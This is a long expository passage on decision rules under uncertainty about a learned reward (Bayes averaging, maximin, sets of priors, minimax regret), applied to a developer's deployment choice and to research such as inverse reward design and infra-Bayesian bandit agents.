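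The theorem is a much weaker argument for any particular prior. In the developer's table, all three options are admissible, and each is the Bayes choice under some prior. If "slightly off" has a probability of 0.1, deploying is best when "badly off" has a probability of 0.02, a limited release is best at 0.3, and keeping the current system is best at 0.6. Even the maximin choice is best under some prior, and *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes a worst-case rule as the best response to the prior that is least favourable to the decision-maker. Each option in the table is best under a range of priors, so choosing an option does not identify a single prior, although *On Experiments* (2025) treats choosing an admissible rule as equivalent to choosing a prior.

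The theorem also does not imply that people must act on the probabilities they hold. A developer who believes "badly off" has a probability of 0.02 and still keeps the current system has not chosen a dominated option. They have acted as a Bayesian with a more pessimistic prior would. Showing that this is a mistake again requires something like Savage's axioms.

The converse of the theorem needs a prior that gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a developer could also deploy with no means of rollback, an option worth 10, 2 and −40. Deploy dominates this option, but if the developer gives "badly off" a probability of zero, the two have the same average and the Bayes criterion permits either. With infinitely many states, as with the possible settings of a neural network, the theorem itself can fail. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*,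 note that without certain compactness and continuity conditions, some admissible rules are not Bayes under any ordinary prior. They restore the link by allowing priors that give some states a positive probability smaller than any ordinary positive number.

### Computing a posterior over rewards

The developer's probabilities should reflect what people's choices have revealed. For two candidate rewards $A$ and $B$ and data $D$, Bayes' theorem gives

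$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

The earlier rewards A and B agree that careful answers beat careless ones but disagree about length. If both are equally probable at first and one rater prefers the short careful answer to the long careful one, the last fraction is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 88%. If three raters all prefer the short answer, the odds in favor of A are about 400 to 1.

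Real rewards have many adjustable numbers, so nobody can list all the candidates. Algorithms instead sample rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and tends to stay longer where the data fit better. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) lists methods of this kind for learning from demonstrations, comparisons and rewards that engineers write.

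Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, work with the last of these. They ask a designer to write a separate reward for each of several training environments, since it is easier to get one room right than five at once. Each written reward then counts as evidence about a single true reward, an idea they took from an earlier method called inverse reward design. If $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward written for environment $M_i$, and $\xi_i$ the behaviour that it produces there, they assume that

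$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\,\theta)}}{Z_i(\theta)},$$

where $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the value of that behaviour if $\theta$ is the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job. They multiply these probabilities over all the environments, then by the prior. The expensive part is $Z_i(\theta)$, which adds up the numerator over every reward the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do, so Ratner and colleagues estimate the sum from a random sample of rewards.

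### Why the mean reward is enough

One might expect a system that optimises over thousands of candidate rewards to behave very differently from one that optimises a single reward. Under the Bayes criterion it doesn't. Let $\tau$ be a course of behaviour, $P(\tau\mid\pi)$ its probability under policy $\pi$, and $\bar R(\tau) = \sum_R P(R\mid D)\,R(\tau)$ its posterior-mean reward. Then the average value of the policy over all candidates is

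$$\begin{aligned}\sum_R P(R\mid D) \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi)\,R(\tau) &= \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi) \sum_R P(R\mid D)\,R(\tau)\\ &= \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi)\,\bar R(\tau).\end{aligned}$$

The last expression is the ordinary value of $\pi$ under the single reward $\bar R$, so a policy that is best on average over the possible rewards is also best under $\bar R$. The KL penalty in the training objective doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on which reward is true. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the experiments by Ratner and colleagues, one can average the weights. With neural networks one has to average the scores, because a network with averaged weights generally doesn't give the average score.

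The posterior mean discards all information about how much the candidate rewards disagree. If A and B are equally probable, the short careful answer, worth 3 under A and 1 under B, has a mean of 2. So does the long careful answer, worth 1 under A and 3 under B, and so would a careful answer of medium length worth 2 under both. Training a policy on the mean reward would not favor the medium answer, although it is the only one of the three whose value is certain. Training would also treat an answer worth 102 under one reward and −98 under the other the same as these three, because its mean is also 2.

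The proof assumes that the probabilities of events do not depend on which reward is true. This assumption fails when people can correct the system. If a user stops a robot because they dislike its behaviour, what happens next depends on the true reward, and the interruption is evidence about that reward. Averaging still works in that case, but no single fixed reward can replace the whole posterior. The replacement also fails if a developer cares about something other than the average, for example if they give large losses more weight than the reward values already do.

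Javed and colleagues report that Bayesian methods commonly use either the mean reward or the most probable one, and the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose the probabilities that the reward is accurate, slightly off and badly off are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A developer who considers only the most probable state assumes the reward is accurate and deploys. The averages are 0.2 for Deploy and 2.1 for Limited release, so a developer who uses the Bayes criterion chooses Limited release. Averaging can therefore lead to considerable caution when the probability of a large loss is substantial.

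Ratner and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, and they acknowledge that this simple method ignores uncertainty about the reward. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the values of different terrains on five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across both studies, people took 51.4% less time on average when they designed a reward for each environment separately than when they designed one reward for all environments together. Designing separately also led to behaviour with 69.8% less regret in new environments.

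Some of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from designing separately, so Ratner and colleagues also ran the same inference on the jointly designed rewards. On the grid maps this reduced the regret of the joint designs, but the separate designs still did better. Participants could see the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The results support treating written rewards as evidence, but they don't compare averaging with a more cautious use of the same posterior, because both conditions used the mean whenever they used a posterior. A follow-up with 80 participants found the highest regret when many rewards produced the desired behaviour in each environment and many also did so in all of them at once, a situation in which the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

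### How much the prior decides

Fix the probability of "slightly off" at 0.1, let $p$ be the probability of "badly off", and give the remaining $0.9 - p$ to "accurate". The averages are

$$\text{Deploy: } 9.2 - 30p, \qquad \text{Limited release: } 4.8 - 9p, \qquad \text{Keep: } 0.$$

Deploy is best up to $p \approx 0.21$, Limited release from there to about 0.53, and Keep beyond that. Fairly large disagreements about $p$ can therefore leave the choice unchanged. Two developers who put $p$ at 0.02 and 0.15 would both deploy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven.

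The averages are most sensitive to the prior when an error would do the most harm. Multiplying the "badly off" column by 20, as in the earlier rescaling, lowers the thresholds to about 1.4% and 5.6%. The verdict can then depend on whether $p$ is 1% or 2%, and few people could defend one of those figures over the other.

The usual reply is that evidence reduces disagreement between people with different priors. Suppose one developer starts with $p = 0.02$ and another with $p = 0.4$. Under the original values, the first would deploy and the second would choose a limited release. The system then passes a test. It was certain to pass if the reward was accurate or slightly off, but had only a one in ten chance if the reward was badly off. The second developer's $p$ falls to about 0.06, and both now deploy.

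This depends entirely on the test. Where partial identification means that a badly off reward would pass as often as an accurate one, the second fraction in Bayes' theorem equals one, and

$$\frac{P(\text{badly off}\mid D)}{P(\text{accurate}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{badly off})}{P(\text{accurate})}$$

however much data arrives. The two developers can apply Bayes' theorem without error and still disagree about those odds as much as on the first day. The posterior is still a single, precise set of probabilities, and a report that gives only the final figure doesn't reveal which part came from data and which from the prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* cites a 2015 result by Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan that posteriors can be highly sensitive to the prior.

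Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that any choice of prior is arbitrary without information, and that if the prior affects the decision, it is more rational to admit that one has no basis for a prior than to adopt one. They also find Savage's axioms more compelling for states that arise naturally than for states that an analyst has constructed. "Accurate", "slightly off" and "badly off" are clearly constructed. A Bayesian can answer that the developer has to do something, and that by the complete class theorem any sensible choice will match some prior anyway. That is true, but finding a prior that matches a choice already made gives no reason to believe that prior.

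### Are simpler rewards more probable?

One proposal for a less arbitrary prior is to give simpler possibilities more weight. Dominitz and Manski discuss a well-known example from 2007, in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's universal intelligence as its average performance over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, and wrote that this is generally considered the rational thing to do. In the usual mathematical version, each extra binary digit in the shortest description of a possibility halves its weight.

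Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. Even with a definition, they see no good reason to think the simpler of two hypotheses is more likely to be true, and they observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. They distinguish this belief from a more modest argument in machine learning for preferring simple models, which take less computation and often predict better from limited data. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has defended a preference for simple models on such grounds without assuming that the truth is simple. On that view, a developer may fit a simple reward model for practical reasons without thinking that people's real wishes are simple.

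Suppose raters never check facts. Then "score answers by how much the user likes them" and "score answers by how much the user would like them after checking the facts" predict the same ratings. The second description is the first plus a condition, so the first is simpler by most measures. If the condition adds ten bits, the prior favours the first by about 1,000 to 1, and no number of these ratings will change that ratio. Yet most users would surely insist on the condition.

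A weaker preference for simplicity is hard to avoid. Infinitely many descriptions are possible, but only finitely many have any given length, and the probabilities must add up to one, so long descriptions must receive very little probability on average. But this doesn't determine which of two particular rewards is more probable, which is what a developer needs to know when both fit equally well. Dominitz and Manski therefore have the stronger argument on this point.

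### Working with a doubtful prior

A Bayesian who concedes that no prior is clearly right can still report how the verdict changes across plausible priors. In the original table, showing that $p$ is below 0.21 is enough to settle the verdict. If every prior the evaluators find reasonable puts $p$ below 0.21, their disagreement about the prior doesn't affect the verdict. If some put it above and others below, the evaluators know that they disagree about which side of 0.21 $p$ falls on, but they still have to resolve that disagreement.

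Dominitz and Manski recommend the same kind of sensitivity analysis for assumptions about missing data. Suppose 80% of users rate a system's answers and 70% of those approve. If nothing is known about the users who gave no rating, overall approval could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. Assuming that their approval rate is within ten percentage points of the raters' rate narrows the range to between 68% and 72%. The common assumption that both groups approve at the same rate gives exactly 70%. One can start with no assumptions and add them, or start with strong assumptions and remove them, to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

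Developers can also obtain probabilities by asking people who know the system well. One method is to offer them a choice between two imaginary bets for the same prize. The first pays if the reward turns out to be badly off, and the second pays if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If an expert is indifferent when 15 balls in 100 are red, their probability is 0.15. A single question with 21 red balls would almost be enough for the developer's decision. However, nobody observes the true reward directly, so it may never become clear whether the first bet would have paid. Experts whose past forecasts nobody could check have had little chance to learn how good their judgement is, and asking more experts will not reveal a blind spot they all share.

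The third reply is to treat further testing as an option of its own. Take $p = 0.3$, where the best immediate choice is the limited release, worth 2.1. Suppose the developer can first run the test that a badly off reward passes one time in ten. If the system passes, the developer deploys, and if it fails, the developer keeps the current system. The average value of this plan is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times (-20) = 5.6,$$

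so the test is worth running if it costs less than 3.5, including the cost of delay. At $p = 0.02$ the same calculation gives a value of only 0.36. A test that a badly off reward would always pass is worth nothing at any $p$, however many cases it contains.

Counting the value of tests thus directs effort towards evidence that could change the decision, unlike averaging over a fixed set of three options. But the calculation still uses the prior, so a developer who is certain that the reward is accurate will value every test at zero and have no reason to run one that could show that it isn't.

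## Protecting against the worst possible reward

A developer who distrusts every prior can decide without probabilities by following Wald, who treated a statistical decision as a game between the statistician and nature. The statistician chooses a rule, nature chooses the state, and the statistician bears the loss. If nature tries to make that loss as large as possible, the best rule is the one whose worst loss is smallest. This criterion is called maximin when stated in terms of gains. In the developer's table, nature would choose "badly off" against both Deploy and Limited release, so the developer keeps the current system.

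The game against Nature doesn't by itself justify the minimax rule, because Nature isn't trying to maximize the experimenter's loss. Wald defended the rule only as "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when there is no prior or the experimenter doesn't know it. Economists later developed stronger arguments after noticing that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones and asking whether they are wrong to do so.

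### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but in unknown proportions. A person wins \$100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No probability fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn for black must think that black has less than a 50% chance in the second, and someone who prefers it for red must think the same of red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

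Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that such a person has too little information about the second urn to form a single prior. The person considers a whole set of priors and values each bet by its lowest average over the set. If the chance of black could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is worth \$30 in the second urn and \$50 in the first. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of priors, the criterion is

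$$\max_{c \in C}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \sum_{s} P(s)\, w(c,s).$$

This criterion is the Bayes criterion if $\mathcal{P}$ contains one prior, and maximin if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, including those that put all the weight on one state.

Suppose again that the developer gives "slightly off" a probability of 0.1 and is unsure about $p$, the probability of "badly off". The averages for Deploy and Limited release fall as $p$ rises, while Keep stays at zero, so only the highest value of $p$ in the range matters. If $p$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.15, the developer deploys. If the range extends to 0.4, the lowest averages are −2.8 for Deploy and 1.2 for Limited release, so the developer chooses the limited release. If it extends to 0.9, both are negative and the developer keeps the current system.

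Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the criterion from axioms, much as Savage derived averaging. They still require that a person can rank any two options without cycles, that tiny changes in the odds don't reverse a strict preference, and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. But they weaken independence, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle in their framework. Independence usually requires someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ to also prefer a lottery between $f$ and any third option to the same lottery with $g$ in place of $f$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to like a lottery between them at least as much as either one.

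The earlier rewards A and B show why someone would want this. Under A, the short careful answer is worth 3 and the long careful answer is worth 1. Under B, the values are swapped. A coin toss between the answers is worth 2 on average under either reward. Someone indifferent between the two answers might well prefer the toss because each answer hedges the other, but full independence rules out that preference.

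Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks options as if by their lowest average over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless they are indifferent between all options, their preferences determine the set uniquely. But because the set comes from the preferences, the theorem does not specify how wide it should be. A developer can satisfy every axiom with a narrow set or a very wide one.

### Is it reasonable to avoid unknown odds?

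Suppose a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows either rate. Gilboa and colleagues argue that it would be irrational for the official, who will have to face bereaved parents, to pick a probability arbitrarily and act on it. They say the official has two ordinary alternatives. The official could follow a default, such as established medical practice, until there is good reason to depart from it, or plan for the worst case (maximin). They concede that both have flaws, since defaults protect the status quo for its own sake and maximin violates the sure-thing principle. In their view, some situations have no perfectly rational choice.

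Following the default and avoiding the worst case both lead the developer to choose Keep, but they may lead the official to different choices. If the virus could kill far more babies than the vaccine could, avoiding the worst case is a reason to include the vaccine, even though the default is to leave it out.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that Ellsberg's choices stop looking sensible once a second decision follows the first. Of the 120 balls in their urn, 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The last column gives each bet's lowest average payoff over all possible proportions.

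| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Suppose the person only has to choose between black and red, and yellow pays 10 either way. They plan to choose red, which guarantees an average of 6.67. Before they choose, someone offers to tell them for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the chance of black could be anything from one third to one. Black is now worth at least 3.33 and red may be worth nothing, so the person switches to black.

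Someone who foresees the switch knows that hearing the answer will leave them with "black or yellow", so they would pay up to 3.33 not to hear it. Someone who doesn't foresee it may pay a small fee for the chance to add red, change their mind, and end up with a bet they could have had without the fee. Sticking to the original plan avoids both problems, but then money already spent affects the choice. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the person first pays a price. At a price of 3 they pay and bet on red, and at a price of 4 they don't pay and bet on black. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in the money already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone should be embarrassed to have such behaviour pointed out to them.

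In *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), the economist Siniscalchi replied that people can have any two of the following, but not all three: complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that they always carry out. He agrees that paying for a dominated bet is irrational, but argues that refusing information is a trade-off, because in the example the information comes with an opportunity to abandon the plan. If people could bind themselves to a plan in advance, free information could never hurt them, since they could choose a plan that ignores it.

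A developer can often commit to a plan before a test by writing down what they will do after each result. This removes the reason to refuse the test, but the developer may still end up following a plan that no longer looks best once the result is known.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also attribute Ellsberg's choices to a habit of suspicion. In ordinary life this habit is wise, because whoever offers a bet may know more or be able to change the odds, but people carry it into laboratories where nobody can tamper with the urn. A developer who buys a reward model from a seller who knows its faults has good reason for such suspicion. The case is less clear for training, which pushes the model toward answers that the learned reward overrates but doesn't change which reward is true. The table should therefore represent training's effect by a larger loss under "badly off", not by different probabilities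 for the columns.

The critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) also concede, in *Rejoinder*, that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Their examples show that acting on a set of priors has real drawbacks when decisions are made in sequence, but not that a single prior for "badly off" would have any basis.

### Inverse reward design

Ratner and colleagues treated written rewards as evidence and then planned with the posterior mean. They built on the method in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which used the posterior more cautiously. In that paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The engineer tests it on a map of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never thought about.

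As in Ratner and colleagues' version, the robot assumes that the engineer probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour on the training map, and it uses this assumption to judge which rewards the engineer might have intended. One approximation avoids the computationally demanding exact calculation by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it a number of times, and infers which rewards would explain it. The more skilled the robot assumes the engineer is, the more demonstrations it uses.

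The training map had no lava, so a large penalty for lava and a large bonus for it would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the probabilities for that part of the reward stay the same as in the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, a robot that plans with the mean reward treats lava as neutral ground and may drive across it.

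Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and choose the route

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of route $\xi$, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. Some of the sampled candidates will penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

The experiments tested the method on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easiest condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward did not account for it. In another, two sensors that always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. In the two hardest conditions, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Robots that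 took the written reward literally drove into lava more often than robots that combined the posterior with worst-case planning. Every method did much worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the cautious robots did worse because the intended reward was harder to infer from the classifier's output than from the raw numbers.

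None of the robots in this comparison planned with the posterior mean, so the results don't separate the benefit of the posterior from the benefit of worst-case planning. The only measure was the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

The planner can also take its worst case in two ways, once for the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives −5 for sand and +5 for gravel, and another gives the reverse. A route across one cell of each is worth 0 under both candidates, but the step-by-step minimum is −10, which neither candidate assigns to the route. The harsher step-by-step version nevertheless worked better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because their sample of rewards was limited. When the planner uses one candidate for the whole route, it guards against every danger only if a single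 sampled reward penalises all of them.

### The choice of baseline

The maximin choice depends on the zero point in each state, as the case of a harmful current system showed. The developer can also measure every option in its table relative to Deploy or Limited release instead of the current system.

| Option set to zero | Lowest value of Deploy | Lowest value of Limited release | Lowest value of Keep | Maximin choice |
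|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | −5 | −10 | Deploy |
| Limited release | −16 | 0 | −5 | Limited release |
| Keep | −20 | −4 | 0 | Keep |

The reference option is worth zero in every state, so maximin prefers it to any option that does worse in even one state, because that option's lowest value is below zero. Using maximin with the current system as the reference therefore means rejecting any new system that would be worse than the current one under some candidate reward.

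Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the same problem for a robot with two possible actions, and they tried three baselines. Setting the value of the starting cell to zero makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Setting the average features from training to zero makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The third baseline adjusts each candidate for the total reward available on the map. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, staying put is sensible for a robot in a warehouse at night but dangerous for one halfway across a road.

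### Why maximin is so cautious

Savage reviewed Wald's theory in 1951 and called the maximin rule ultra-pessimistic. In the developer's example, the rule chooses Keep whether the probability of "badly off" is 0.5 or one in a billion. Most of the values don't affect the choice either. If deployment were worth a million under an accurate reward and −0.01 under a badly off one, the rule would still keep the current system. Even a test that a badly off reward would pass only one time in a million doesn't change the choice, because "deploy if the system passes" still has a slightly negative average in that state.

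Maximin's choice depends on whether the table includes the "badly off" column. Without it, the lowest values are 2 for Deploy, 3 for Limited release and 0 for Keep, so maximin chooses the limited release. Somebody has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to include, and that seems to require a rough idea of how likely each one is. As evaluators think of more possible rewards, they add more columns, and an additional column can lower an option's worst case but never raise it.

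A robot that plans for the worst possible reward will avoid a new object if it doesn't know what the object is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer about what it finds.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined such questions with cautious planning on simulated maps. A program with access to the true reward answered in place of a human. The cautious planners gave up a lot of reward while they were uncertain. Some stayed close to the start and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". A mild penalty for uncertainty worked better than taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. Most of the loss disappeared once the answers had nearly identified the true reward, but by then a planner that averaged over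 the possible rewards was also close to optimal.

### When refusing to learn is right

Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and assumes the worst case where it doesn't. When it updates on evidence, it keeps track of what it would have received in the cases the evidence has ruled out. In the example with the yellow balls, it would therefore stick to red and have no reason to refuse the information. Money already spent can still affect its choice, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain.

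In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers, called arms, that pay out at random. In one experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before every pull. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2, which pays at least 0.4 on average, and would do so even if arm 1 kept paying more.

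The rival Bayesian agents were easy to beat because each was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have chosen arm 2.

Staying with arm 2 is right if the mechanism is hostile, since it could let arm 1 give frequent rewards until the agent switches and then cut its probability to 0.3. If the probabilities are fixed, staying can waste many rewards. For example, if arm 1 always gives a reward with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, the agent gives up about 300 rewards over a thousand pulls. Fifty pulls of each arm would usually reveal the difference. Even if arm 1 were worse by the widest possible margin, trying it fifty times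 would lose 25 rewards on average.

In another experiment, one arm paid with a fixed probability of 0.7 and the other with a fixed probability of 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. The world could also be risky, meaning that the better-paying arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm paid better but not to whether the world was risky, so it planned for the worst case. It learned which arm paid better in order to avoid it.

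| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution made a very large difference when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but none when it was right. In mostly safe worlds, caution lost about as much reward as pulling the worse arm 99 times. The regrets imply that pulling the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that averages over worlds should therefore avoid the better arm when the probability of a risky world is above 4%, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent avoids it at any probability.

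The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior could not correct it in time, because the only clear sign of a trap was the catastrophe. A developer is in a similar position if only full deployment would reveal that a reward is badly wrong. If an easy test would reveal it, the developer's position is closer to the case of the two arms with fixed probabilities, where refusing to learn is a waste.

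## Minimising the largest regret

Savage (1972) argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* that maximin is untenable, and proposed minimising the largest regret instead. In his example, a person is about to climb a ladder that might be dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Maximin makes tests irrelevant here, as it did for the developer, so the person throws the ladder away however many tests it has passed.

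Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9, and throwing away a sound one has a regret of 2. Throwing away a defective ladder or using a sound one has no regret. Suppose a sound ladder always passes a free test and a defective one passes one time in ten. Using the ladder only if it passes has no regret if it is sound and an average regret of 0.9 if it is defective. The largest regret is 2 for throwing the ladder away untested and 9 for using it untested, so minimax regret favours running the test and acting on the result.

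Regret leaves out unavoidable losses. The owner of a defective ladder loses at least 1 whatever they do, so that loss counts against neither option. A missed gain does count, as it did against Keep.

Savage called the quantity "loss". He thought "regret" was emotionally charged and wrongly suggested that people always find out what they missed. The developer, for example, may well never find out.

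### Releasing to some of the users

Suppose the developer has only two options, Deploy and Keep, but can deploy to any share $q$ of users, and that gains and harms are proportional to the number of users. The regret is then $10(1-q)$ if the reward is accurate, $2(1-q)$ if it is slightly off and $20q$ if it is badly off. The largest regret is smallest at $q = 1/3$, where the first and last are both about 6.7, compared with a largest regret of 10 for Keep and 20 for Deploy.

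The maximin choice is to release to nobody, because the lowest value is $-20q$. The Bayes criterion gives no reason to split the users either, because the average value is linear in $q$, so releasing to nobody or to everyone is always at least as good as releasing to only some users.

In general, if an accurate reward would bring a gain of $G$ and a very inaccurate one a harm of $H$, the share of users who get the new system under minimax regret is $G/(G+H)$. With a harm of 1,000 instead of 20, about 1% of users would still get it.

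The developer could also draw lots, with a one in three chance that everyone gets the new system. The average regrets are the same as with a fractional release, but either everyone gets it or no one does. Such lotteries are common in the theory. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows for a large class of problems that when partial identification is severe enough, every minimax-regret rule sometimes randomises, while a maximin planner may ignore the data. A fractional release is easier to defend in public than a lottery, but it works as a hedge only if fewer users means less harm. If releasing the system to anyone did the full harm of 20, for instance because one user could publish something dangerous, Keep would again minimise the largest regret.

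The watched release in the original table has a largest regret of 5, which is lower than that of a simple release to a third of users. Combining the watched release with a 1 in 21 chance of full deployment lowers the largest regret only to about 4.8.

None of these numbers depends on how likely the reward is to be badly wrong, a difficulty Savage raised against his own proposal. Suppose someone offers an even bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take it, but Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment.

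Savage was willing to defend the rule when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what the serious alternatives put at risk. A person who follows the rule can then tell any critic the most they could lose, and the critic can't name another option with a maximum as low. Savage thought this happens fairly often, because cheap observations can shrink the largest regret even when a lot is at stake. The largest regret in the developer's table isn't small enough yet. Although 5 is a quarter of what deploying risks, it is half of everything there is to gain.

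### Finding the policy with the smallest largest regret

A real policy makes many choices in sequence, and the rewards that remain possible usually form a continuum. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to apply minimax regret in this setting. They assume that the developer knows how the environment responds to each action but knows only bounds on the reward, for example that a certain action in a certain situation is worth between 2 and 7. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all rewards within those bounds.

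They describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. With the discount factor of 0.95 that they used on random test problems, these visit frequencies add up to 20. The value of the policy under reward $r$ is then a simple sum:

$$r \cdot f = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a).$$

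Not every list of numbers describes a possible policy, because a robot can only be in a situation if it started there or came from another one. If $\alpha(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the frequencies have to satisfy

$$\sum_a f(s',a) = \alpha(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a).$$

Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy this condition correspond to a policy. Dividing each $f(s,a)$ by the total for that situation gives the policy's probability of each action. Both the value and the condition are linear in $f$, so standard optimisation software can handle them.

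Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages:

$$\begin{aligned} R(f,r) &= \max_{g}\; (r\cdot g - r\cdot f),\\ MR(f,\mathcal{R}) &= \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} R(f,r),\\ MMR(\mathcal{R}) &= \min_{f} MR(f,\mathcal{R}). \end{aligned}$$

The first line measures how far $f$ falls short of the best policy $g$ for one particular reward. The second finds the reward for which this shortfall is largest, as if an adversary chose it after seeing the policy. The third finds the policy that minimises this largest shortfall. If that shortfall is 4, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 4, whichever reward in $\mathcal{R}$ is the true one.

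The same problem can be written as a search for the smallest number $\delta$ such that $r\cdot g - r\cdot f \le \delta$ for every policy $g$ and every possible reward $r$. This gives infinitely many constraints, but usually only a few matter, so Regan and Boutilier alternate between two smaller problems. The master problem finds the best policy given the constraints collected so far. The subproblem finds the reward and alternative policy that give this policy the largest regret. If that regret exceeds the master problem's $\delta$, the reward and alternative policy become a new constraint and the master problem is solved again. Otherwise, the search ends.

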